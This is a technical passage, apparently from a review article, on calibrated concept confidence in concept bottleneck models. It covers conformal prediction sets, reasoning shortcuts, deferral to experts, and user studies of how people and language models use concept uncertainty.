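$$\Gamma' = \{c \in \Gamma : c \text{ entails a label in } \Upsilon\}, \qquad \Upsilon' = \{y \in \Upsilon : \text{some } c \in \Gamma \text{ entails } y\}.$$

One pass is enough. If a label survives, some listed assignment entails it, and that assignment survives because it entails a listed label, so a second pass would remove nothing. The result is the largest consistent pair of sets inside the original ones. "Conciseness" here means only that COCOCO removes what the rules contradict. It keeps everything else, however unlikely.

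The revised set also records which values go together. If the digit sets are {6, 7} and {4, 5} and the only listed sum is 11, the remaining pairs are (6, 5) and (7, 4). Both digits are still uncertain, but knowing one determines the other.

Sometimes both revised sets are empty, as with the digits 6 and 5 and the sums {12, 13}, because 6 and 5 add up to 11. If the rules are right, at least one of the original sets did not contain the truth, so an empty result is a good reason to ask a person.

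#### The coverage after revision

Let $\alpha$ be the miss rate of the label set and $\beta$ that of the concept set. If both sets contain the truth and the rules are right, the true concepts entail the true label, so each protects the other from removal. The revision can lose the truth only if at least one set missed it to begin with, which happens with a probability of at most $\alpha + \beta$. Hence

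$$P(\text{both revised sets contain the truth}) \ge 1 - \alpha - \beta.$$

If each of the two sets has a miss rate of 10%, the guarantee is 80%. The actual coverage would be 81% if the sets missed independently and 90% if they always missed on the same inputs. Setting both miss rates to 5% raises the guarantee after revision to 90% but makes the lists longer.

### Results on eight data sets

Bortolotti and colleagues tested COCOCO on DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks with miss rates of 10% on each side. They used a fifth of each test set for calibration and averaged over ten runs. Four of the tasks use pairs of handwritten digits, including one in which the label says only whether the sum is even or odd. The others are:

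- chest X-rays with four possible findings, such as a fracture, where the label is the number of findings present;
- CEBaB, with the overall rating added as a fifth concept and the most common of the five values as the label;
- CIFAR-10 and RIVAL-10, which has the same ten classes, with seven attributes such as wings and wheels. The attributes come from the class, not from the individual photograph.

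The table shows the results for DeepProbLog. The first four models were trained with concept annotations and the last four with labels only, but all of them needed annotated concepts for calibration.

| Data set | Possible assignments | Assignments listed, before and after revision | Concept coverage, before and after | Labels listed | Label coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 16 | 5.3 → 2.9 | 91% → 83% | 1.6 | 88% |
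| RIVAL-10 | 128 | 6.3 → 5.9 | 92% → 84% | 1.2 | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 20.8 → 18.9 | 93% → 88% | 1.8 | 90% |
| CEBaB | 1,024 | 75.1 → 53.5 | 90% → 83% | 2.3 | 87% |
| Digit sums, all pairs | 100 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 90% → 90% | 0.9 | 90% |
| MNIST-Half | 25 | 25.0 → 2.2 | 100% → 89% | 0.9 | 89% |
| MNIST-Even-Odd | 100 | 100.0 → 12.1 | 100% → 90% | 1.6 | 90% |
| Even or odd sum | 100 | 46.8 → 27.9 | 93% → 84% | 0.9 | 90% |

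The results are most encouraging for chest X-rays. The model's single most probable assignment is right for only 47% of patients, but a list of about three assignments contains the right one for 83%. An earlier method that revises only the label set leaves 5.3 assignments on this task, and only 55% of them agree with a label it lists. On CEBaB, the same level of coverage requires more than 50 assignments, which is too many for a person to read.

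Concept coverage after revision is above 80% on every task, as the bound requires, but often below 90%. Bortolotti and colleagues' conclusion that COCOCO "consistently attains target coverage" therefore holds for the 80% that the theory guarantees, but not for the 90% target set for each side.

A prediction set can also be right less often than the model it comes from. With all digit pairs, DeepProbLog gets 98% of the sums right, but its label sets contain the correct sum only 90% of the time. The method is set to 90% coverage and reaches it by leaving about one set in ten empty, so a user of an accurate model should choose a lower miss rate.

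The revision helps only when the label set excludes at least one label. For Logic Tensor Networks on the chest X-rays, the initial label set contained all five labels for every patient, and the revision shortened the concept list only from 6.58 to 6.56.

The revision takes little extra time on these tasks, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues say this becomes a bottleneck on BDD-OIA, which they did not test.

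#### Fixing the length of the list

A doctor might prefer to choose the length of the list and be told the coverage. A variant called COCOCO* allows this by replacing the ranked scores with e-values. The e-value of a candidate answer is its score divided by the average of the calibration scores and its own:

$$E = \frac{(n+1)\,s}{s_1 + \dots + s_n + s}.$$

For the true answer, the expected value of $E$ is at most 1. Since $E$ is never negative, it can reach 10 at most 10% of the time, so listing every candidate with an e-value below 10 gives at least 90% coverage. The average of several concepts' e-values also has an expected value of at most 1, so there is no need to divide the miss rate among the concepts. But the rule is conservative, and at a fixed miss rate it produced longer lists than ordinary COCOCO on all but two of the data sets.

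On the chest X-rays, Bortolotti and colleagues limited the lists to an average of two labels and five assignments, so the list for a particular patient can be longer. The lists averaged 1.8 labels and 3.6 assignments, with coverage of 91% and 89%. The paper compares these coverage rates with theoretical targets of 82% and 77%, but those targets apply before the revision. Adding the two miss rates, as in the paper's theorem, gives a guarantee of only 59% after the revision.

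### When the rules are incomplete or wrong

The bound of $1 - \alpha - \beta$ assumes that the true concepts always lead to the true label. If they do so only part of the time, the guarantee for the label set falls to

$$(1-\beta)\,\delta - \alpha,$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the true label follows from the concept set, given that this set contains the true concepts.

Bortolotti and colleagues test this on CIFAR-10 and RIVAL-10, where the chosen attributes do not distinguish dogs from horses or cars from trucks. They set $\delta$ to 0.8 because always choosing the same class from each pair gets two of the ten classes wrong. The guarantee is then 62%, and the reported label coverage on RIVAL-10 is 89%.

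The test is probably easier than it looks. In the same experiments, the labels that follow from the concept set include the true one only 74% of the time. The revised label set is a subset of those labels, so it cannot contain the true one more often, yet its reported coverage is 15 points higher. The CIFAR-10 results have the same contradiction, with 75% for the labels that follow from the concept set and 90% for the revised set. Most likely, the revision kept both "dog" and "horse" when the attributes fitted both, while the calculation behind the lower figures picked one of them. If so, the rules never removed a true label, and $\delta$ was effectively 1.

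None of the experiments uses false rules, which could do more harm. Suppose a programmer forgets pedestrians and writes that a car must stop only for a red light. An image shows a pedestrian and no red light, and the label set correctly contains only "stop". The concept set contains two assignments, "pedestrian only" and "pedestrian and red light". The first is true, but it means "go" under the faulty rule, so the revision removes it and keeps the false one. The one remaining assignment is consistent with the label, so the user sees no sign of a problem.

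### What happens under a reasoning shortcut

On MNIST-Even-Odd, where DeepProbLog learns a reasoning shortcut, the concept set before revision contains all 100 pairs of digits. The model gives the true digits such low probabilities that their scores on the calibration images are extremely high. A threshold high enough to include them as often as required also includes every other digit. The set therefore has 100% coverage but gives no information about the image.

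After revision, the list has 12.1 pairs and a coverage of 90%, but the digit predictions contribute nothing to this result. Bortolotti and colleagues got the same 12.1 pairs and the same coverage when they ignored the concept set and listed every pair that adds up to a sum in the label set.

This is easy to check with Logic Tensor Networks, because their label sets on this task contain one sum on average. Seven pairs of digits add up to 6, nine add up to 10 and seven add up to 12. The average over the sums in the task is 8 pairs, and the revised sets contain 8.05 on average. Anyone who knew the predicted sum could write almost the same list without running the digit classifier.

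A concept set that contains every concept is a warning that the extractor's scores don't help, and revision hides this warning by shortening the set. Users should therefore see the set's length both before and after revision.

#### Guarantees from labels alone

Listing every assignment that fits the label set has the advantage of needing no concept annotations. If the rules are right, the list contains the true assignment whenever the label set contains the true label, so its coverage is at least $1 - \alpha$, whatever the extractor has learned. This is the paper's strongest general guarantee for someone who has only labels.

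How much the list of possible assignments narrows down the concepts depends on the rules. In the driving example, the label set {go} leaves two assignments, and neither contains a red light or a pedestrian. The label set {stop} leaves six, and each of the three concepts is present in some of them and absent from others, so the list is guaranteed to contain the truth but can't be used to tell whether anyone is in the road.

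On the chest X-rays, this method listed 5.0 of the 16 assignments, with a coverage of 89%. On CEBaB, it listed 504 of 1,024. For CIFAR-10, the paper reports an average of 164 assignments, but only 128 exist, so the program must have counted some more than once.

### Guarantees about something other than the concepts

Other work also combines conformal methods with concept models, but the guarantees in these models may not cover whether the concepts are correct.

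*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a conformal method to filter concept annotations before training. GPT-3 lists typical features for each class, and an object detector searches each image for these features and assigns each one a confidence score. Features that score above a cut-off become the image's concept annotations.

The method chooses the cut-off using conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of a miss rate. It uses three losses. The first is lower when the kept features resemble the image more than other classes' features do, the second is lower when they represent the full list for the class, and the third is lower when they differ from one another. Language and image encoders measure the similarities, so calibration needs only class labels. The theorem guarantees that each loss stays below its limit on average.

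It does not guarantee that the features are present. Keeping an extra feature never raises any of the three losses, even if the feature is absent from the image. The limits therefore determine how many features the program must keep, but not how many of those can be wrong. According to the paper, the first loss leads the program to reject "yellow eyes" for a bird without them, but the rule that removes features depends only on the detector's confidence.

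The evidence for the guarantee is also weak. The reported losses come from the same calibration images that determined the cut-off, so they would be below the limits almost automatically. The experiments also probably used a different formula for the first loss from the printed one, which divides the similarity of the kept features by the total for all other classes. With 200 bird species and similar numbers of features for each, the printed formula should give a loss close to 0.99 whichever features the program keeps, yet the reported values are at most 0.7.

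*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the label. The model learns a prototype for each class, a list of the concepts a typical member has. The score of a class is the sum of the differences between the predicted concept probabilities and the prototype's zeros and ones. For example, if the prototype includes a concept and the extractor gives it a probability of 0.7, that concept adds 0.3 to the score. The prediction set contains every class whose score is below the threshold.

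The differences show which concepts make an image atypical of its class, and this can help a user understand a doubtful prediction. But the guarantee covers only the class, so it would hold even for an extractor that infers the concepts from the species.

On CUB, even the label guarantee seems to fail. Zhang and colleagues chose a miss rate of 5% and report that 94.97% of the sets contain the true species, but also that 53.3% of the sets are empty. An empty set cannot contain the true species, so the 94.97% must cover only the non-empty sets. Coverage over all the images is then about 44%, rather than the intended 95%. The same calculation gives about 94% on a set of skin photographs and 95% on RIVAL-10, so the method works when its assumptions hold.

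Zhang and colleagues mention that accuracy on CUB is much lower on the test images than on the training images. If the extractor was trained on the calibration images, their distances would be unusually small and the threshold would be too strict for new photographs, which would explain the empty sets.

### When coverage is misleading

The CUB result shows how much the coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability. A threshold calibrated on daytime images has no guaranteed coverage at night, and users can't detect the change from the prediction sets.

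Bortolotti and colleagues tested the digit tasks only on combinations that also occur in training, so their results do not cover unseen combinations. A shortcut model's label accuracy is close to zero on the unseen sums of MNIST-Half, so a label set calibrated on familiar sums would probably miss the true sum. The revision would then remove the true digits as well. The guarantee from labels alone would fail for the same reason.

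Even when the data don't change, coverage is an average over inputs. If the concept sets contain the truth for every daytime image and half of the night images, and a fifth of the images are taken at night, coverage is 90% overall but 50% for a driver at night.

Rare concepts are the most serious case. Suppose 5% of images contain a pedestrian, and the extractor confidently reports "no pedestrian" every time. With an allowed miss rate of 10%, the set is {no} for every image. Its coverage is 95%, better than the 90% target, but it is wrong on every image with a pedestrian. With an allowed miss rate of 1%, the set becomes {yes, no} for every image, which always contains the truth but gives no information about whether a pedestrian is present.

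One remedy is to calibrate separately on images with and without a pedestrian, so that the guarantee holds for both groups. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% then requires at least 99 calibration images with pedestrians, or about 2,000 randomly chosen images. The same approach works for night and day, but without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual image.

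The true coverage also depends on which examples happen to be in the calibration set. With 175 calibration images, about as many as in the chest X-ray experiment, the true coverage of sets with a 90% target typically differs from its expected value by about two percentage points.

Somebody also has to annotate the concepts in the calibration images, unless the user relies on labels alone. This takes far less work than annotating a training set, and each concept can use different images. But the guarantee, like measured calibration, then depends on how accurate those annotations are.

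## What a user can do with concept confidence

Marconato and colleagues argue that trustworthy concept confidence keeps users from trusting a model's concepts blindly. To do that, the confidence has to improve someone's decisions. It might help them decide which concept to check, which example to annotate, when to withhold a prediction, or how much weight another model should give to a concept.

Some of these decisions only require ranking concepts by confidence, so discrimination is enough. Others require comparing the confidence with an outside number, such as how often a doctor is right, so the confidence must also be calibrated.

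### Choosing which concept to check

The usual rule for correcting a model's concepts is to start with the one whose probability is closest to 0.5. If the probabilities are calibrated, this is the concept most likely to be wrong. Inflating every confidence without changing the order would not change which concept comes first.

On CUB, the stochastic bottleneck models of Vandenhirtz and colleagues predict about 95% of the 112 concepts correctly, leaving about five errors per photograph. Someone checking concepts in random order would need about 19 checks, on average, to find the first error. When the researchers corrected the most uncertain concepts first, concept and label accuracy rose much faster than when they corrected concepts in random order. They show this only as curves and describe the gap as big.

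This comparison uses the same models with and without their confidence, so it is good evidence that the confidence is useful, but weaker evidence that better calibration helps. The stochastic models were better calibrated than ordinary bottlenecks and improved faster under correction, but they can also fix several concepts from one correction, which could explain the faster improvement. For example, when a person marks a bird's primary colour as yellow, a stochastic model also raises the probability of a yellow crown.

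These experiments used a program in place of a human user. It replaced each selected concept with its annotated value, as if the user always knew the answer.

### Choosing what to annotate

A user can also use uncertainty to choose which training examples to annotate. Marconato and colleagues tested this on Kandinsky patterns, a synthetic task with pictures of simple coloured shapes. Each example has three pictures of three shapes each. The first two pictures follow the same combination of rules, such as "all the shapes have the same colour", and the model has to decide whether the third follows it too.

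DeepProbLog was first trained with annotations for ten red squares. Annotations were then requested for further objects, starting with those whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. With plain DeepProbLog, it levelled off at about 75%, no better than with random selection. Label accuracy was high in every case, so it could not have been used to identify which objects needed annotation.

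Plain DeepProbLog probably fails here because of its overconfidence, which makes ranking the concepts by uncertainty say little about which are wrong.

The program can make the requests for single concepts, picked by their own entropy, or for whole images, picked by the entropy of the complete concept assignment. Marconato and colleagues say both entropies are easy to compute because the concepts are independent given the image, so the entropy of an assignment is the sum of the individual concepts' entropies. This independence holds for each extractor in BEARS but not for their average.

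Suppose half the extractors label an image "red light only" and the other half label it "pedestrian only". Each concept has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the sum is 1.39. But the joint entropy is only 0.69, because knowing one concept determines the other. A program that adds the separate entropies will therefore overestimate the uncertainty of images whose uncertain concepts are linked.

### Withholding a prediction or handing it over

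A model can also withhold a prediction when it is too uncertain. *ReCAP* (2026) tests this on five medical image datasets, with a separate uncertainty threshold for each concept. Withholding the predictions above the threshold lowered the concept error rate on all five datasets. The rate fell from 23.3% to 9.6% on BrEaST (breast ultrasound images), from 18.3% to 11.0% on DDR (retinal photographs), and from 8.2% to 2.7% on WBCatt (white blood cell images).

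The share of predictions that the program keeps varies between the data sets, and the error rates mean little without it. If at most half of the withheld predictions on BrEaST were wrong, the program must have withheld at least about a third of all predictions to get the error rate down to 9.6%.

A user can measure uncertainty by how much several models disagree. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses models that are similarly accurate but reach their answers differently. An expert confirms some of the concepts, and the program reweights the models and accepts a label once their weighted agreement is high enough. On the beaver class of AwA2, a set of animal photographs, this method answered more cases with fewer questions than repeated sampling from a single model, and more of its answers were right. One animal class is a small test,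 but the result fits the finding that BEARS identifies doubtful concepts better than variations on one trained network.

Handing a concept to a person makes sense only if the person is more likely than the model to be right about it. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the model learns when to defer, since experts also make mistakes.

Suppose a radiologist is right about bone spurs 90% of the time, however confident the model is. To minimise errors, the model should answer when it is more than 90% likely to be right and hand the rest to the radiologist. If the model is right only 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 0.95, it will keep cases that the radiologist should see. This can happen even if its confidence ranks the cases perfectly, because the 0.9 cut-off is the radiologist's accuracy and works only if the model's confidence matches its own accuracy. CREDENCE's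 routing rules don't compare the model's confidence with human accuracy, and they sent people the reviews on which the model was most accurate.

### Passing uncertainty to another model

The user of a concept model might be another AI model. A medical assistant, for example, could combine the findings of an image classifier with a patient's records. Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, tested whether such a model makes better decisions when it knows how certain each finding is. They gave it the same list of concepts with and without the uncertainty, and did no further training. The concepts came from three kinds of source:

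- On CUB, people had listed a bird's features and marked each one as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The model had to choose among seven to nine species.
- On SUN, a collection of photographs of places, the vision-language model BLIP scored how well each of 20 attributes matched the image. The model received the attributes with the highest scores and chose among four types of place.
- On Derm7pt, a set of skin images, trained classifiers predicted seven findings and gave a confidence for each. The model had to decide whether the lesion was malignant.

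The table shows the average F1 over the possible labels for three language models, which saw only the text. Each cell gives the F1 without the uncertainty, then with it.

| Model | CUB, seven species | SUN, ten attributes | Derm7pt, seven findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.61 → 0.87 | 0.51 → 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.54 → 0.55 |

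Every score improved, but two of the three gains were under three percentage points on Derm7pt, which is the closest to an ordinary concept model. Two other models were also given the images, and their scores on CUB changed by only −0.1 to +2.1 points, probably because they could detect the features directly. All five are small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so stronger current models may give different results.

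#### Whether the models use the numbers

Chatterjee and colleagues tested whether the models used the scores by listing the ten SUN attributes in random order with the correct scores, the same scores shuffled among the attributes, or no scores.

| Model | No scores | Shuffled scores | Correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

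Correct scores helped much more than shuffled ones, so the models matched the scores to the attributes. Two of the models also did somewhat better with shuffled scores than with none, so part of their improvement did not depend on which attributes were certain.

The order of the list seems to matter even more. In the main SUN experiment, the attributes were apparently sorted by score. With this order, Llama and Phi-4 reached 0.86 and 0.82 without seeing any scores, compared with 0.68 and 0.64 when they saw the correct scores but the attributes were in random order. For these two models, sorting the concepts by confidence may help more than stating the confidence, although doing both worked best.

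Stated uncertainty also made weak evidence less harmful. Across the three language models, extending the list from the top three attributes to the top ten turned 18 correct answers into wrong ones without scores and seven with them.

None of this requires the scores to be calibrated. The researchers passed on each score unchanged, so a BLIP score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that the attribute is present 80% of the time. They did not test whether calibrating the scores first would help.

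The scores can also help a user decide whether to trust the final answer, depending on where the scores come from. On SUN, a small classifier that saw only the concept scores predicted whether the language model's answer was right with an AUROC of 0.80 or higher. On Derm7pt, the AUROC for Llama was about 0.63 to 0.65, and on CUB the human certainty ratings did little better than chance. The language model's own uncertainty is a poor substitute. When adding concept confidence corrected a wrong answer from Llama on Derm7pt, the entropy of the answer rose slightly, from 0.67 to 0.69 on average.

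### When the person is unsure too

A concept that the model is uncertain about may also be hard for a person to check. If a bird's tail is outside the frame, a model should give "forked tail" a probability near 0.5. The usual rule then puts this concept at the top of the list to check, even though the person can't see the tail either.

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studies the effect of letting people enter a probability instead of a definite yes or no when they correct a concept. In simulations with handwritten digits and chest X-rays, models trained on definite concept values benefited much less from corrections when the corrections were uncertain. Training on uncertain values restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

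Words such as "probably" are also a problem because a program has to turn them into numbers. Collins and colleagues tried several values for "probably" in the original CUB annotations, and the choice sometimes changed label accuracy a lot. A person who is unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed may still be certain that it is not rounded, and accuracy could fall considerably when the program spread the doubt over every shape.

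To collect more precise answers, the researchers asked 89 people to describe two bird photographs each. For each of 28 features, such as wing colour, participants chose the plausible values and gave each one a probability. This produced 4,984 sets of probabilities, called CUB-S. Most participants had a low ECE, but many of their answers were correct zeros for rare values such as purple, which makes calibration look better. Participants tended to give likely values too much probability and unlikely values too little. A few were very badly calibrated.

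These results depend on what counts as the right answer. Collins and colleagues compared each participant's answers with the average annotation for the species, so someone who reports uncertainty about a hidden tail can appear underconfident even if that is the best answer for the photograph.

When the researchers used the CUB-S answers as corrections, some fixed a wrong species prediction and others made a right one wrong. One reason for the new errors may be that a correction replaces the model's probability. Suppose a calibrated model gives "bone spur" a probability of 0.9, and a person who is right 70% of the time says there is none. If the person's mistakes are independent of the model's, the odds of a spur fall from 9 to $9 \times 0.3 / 0.7 \approx 3.9$, which is a probability of 0.79. A spur is still more likely than not, but an ordinary intervention would set the concept to "absent".

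### Whether people rely on the model more wisely

The largest user studies of concept models so far did not show people any concept confidence. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had 363 people classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent and 342 people tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight. The model used six concepts, each shown as a blue box if the model had detected it and a grey box if it had not.

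| Help from the model | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. The best evidence against blind trust comes from the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw its concepts were right on 68% of these emails, while people who saw only its label were right on 55%. That difference only just reached significance, and the sparrow study found no significant difference of this kind.

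Participants noticed some of the model's mistakes. In the sparrow study, where the features were clearly visible, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email study, where the concepts were more subjective, they changed 22% and 9%. Marking the concepts the model is unsure of might help people find more of the wrong ones, at least where the model has low confidence in its mistakes.

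More than a third of the participants who could change the concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that these remaining participants may simply have been more motivated, although excluding participants who never changed the concepts made no difference in the email study.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave people a slider from 0 to 1 for each concept. Twelve participants with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten skin images with a model that was right on 70% of them. Participants agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time on images where they moved a slider and 82% of the time on the others. Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders brought trust closer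 to the model's real accuracy.

This doesn't follow, because people may move a slider when they already doubt the diagnosis. A person can also agree with the model 70% of the time and still agree in the wrong cases. The experts who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and those who didn't were right 78.0%. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. Seeing the model's concepts improved their decisions, but moving the sliders made them agree with the model more often without significantly improving their accuracy.

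Displayed confidence can change how much people rely on a model. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer diagnosis. High confidence scores increased their trust but led them to rely on the system too much, which made their diagnoses less accurate. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with the system. But the scores apparently described the system's confidence in the diagnosis, not in individual concepts.

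A search for user studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that directly tests the effect of displaying concept confidence. Such a study would show all participants the same concepts, show only some of them the confidence, and measure how often each group follows the model when it is right and when it is wrong. A third group could see overconfident scores, to test whether calibration matters or whether any number has the same effect.

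### Whether an uncertain concept affects the label

Correcting a concept often leaves the label unchanged. In the dermatology study by Furby and colleagues, participants moved a slider 93 times. They switched a concept between present and absent 44 times, and the predicted diagnosis changed only 14 times.

Resolving an uncertain concept may barely change the prediction. Suppose a car stops if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the probabilities are 0.99 for the red light and 0.5 for the pedestrian. The probability of "stop" is then 0.995. It rises to 1 if someone confirms that there is a pedestrian and falls to 0.99 if someone rules one out, so the car stops either way. The same can happen with a learned inference layer when it gives a concept little weight or when other concepts already determine the label.

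The concept closest to 0.5 is therefore not always the best one to check. If a concept has probability $p$, and the label probability would be $y_1$ with the concept present and $y_0$ with it absent, the expected squared change from checking it is

$$p(1-p)(y_1-y_0)^2.$$

This assumes that $p$ is calibrated and that the answer doesn't affect the other concepts. For the pedestrian, the result is 0.000025. For the red light, it is about 0.0025, because the probability of "stop" would drop to 0.5 if there were no red light. Checking the red light is about 100 times as useful for predicting the label, although the model gives it a probability close to 1.

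With several extractors, one can also ask how much their disagreement about a concept contributes to disagreement about the label. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, whose detector-swapping study trained five interchangeable models, do this by freezing the concept:

1. Run each extractor on the image, pass its concepts through the same inference layer, and measure the epistemic uncertainty of the label, which is how much the resulting label predictions disagree.
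2. Replace one concept's probability with its average over all the extractors, and leave the other concepts unchanged.
3. Measure the label's epistemic uncertainty again. The reduction is the part that depends on disagreement about this concept.

For example, suppose one extractor gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. If both give "red light" a probability of 0.01, their probabilities for "stop" are 0.90 and 0.11, and the label's epistemic uncertainty is 0.36. Freezing the probability of "pedestrian" at 0.5 removes the disagreement, because both extractors then give "stop" a probability of 0.505. If both give "red light" a probability of 0.99 instead, the label's epistemic uncertainty is only 0.002, so freezing "pedestrian" hardly changes it.

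In the photograph of the Groove-billed Ani, the five extractors disagreed sharply about grey legs. Freezing that concept removed 0.18 of the label's epistemic uncertainty, among the largest effects of any single concept. Across CUB, images with more disagreement about concepts also had more disagreement about the species, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Images with more disagreement about the species also tended to have more mistakes, but this relationship was weaker, with a correlation of −0.46 between disagreement and correctness.

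Freezing a concept doesn't show how its correct value would affect the prediction. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez say that the disputed leg colour "flips" the prediction to the wrong species, but testing this would require setting the concept to its true value and checking whether the predicted species changes. In the driving example, both extractors give "stop" a probability of 0.505 after freezing, so the label is the same for both but still very uncertain. If all the extractors make the same mistake, freezing has no effect.

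Testing one concept at a time can also miss combined effects. The two extractors that gave the highest probabilities to grey legs on the Ani also gave high probabilities to an all-purpose bill, and the two that gave low probabilities to grey legs did the same for that bill shape. Freezing both concepts together could reduce the disagreement by a different amount than the sum of the reductions from freezing each one alone.

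The results also apply only to the inference layer used in the test. For example, when the probability of a red light is 0.99, a pedestrian probability of 0.5 makes almost no difference to whether an ordinary car should go, but it matters a great deal for an ambulance that may pass red lights only when the road is clear.
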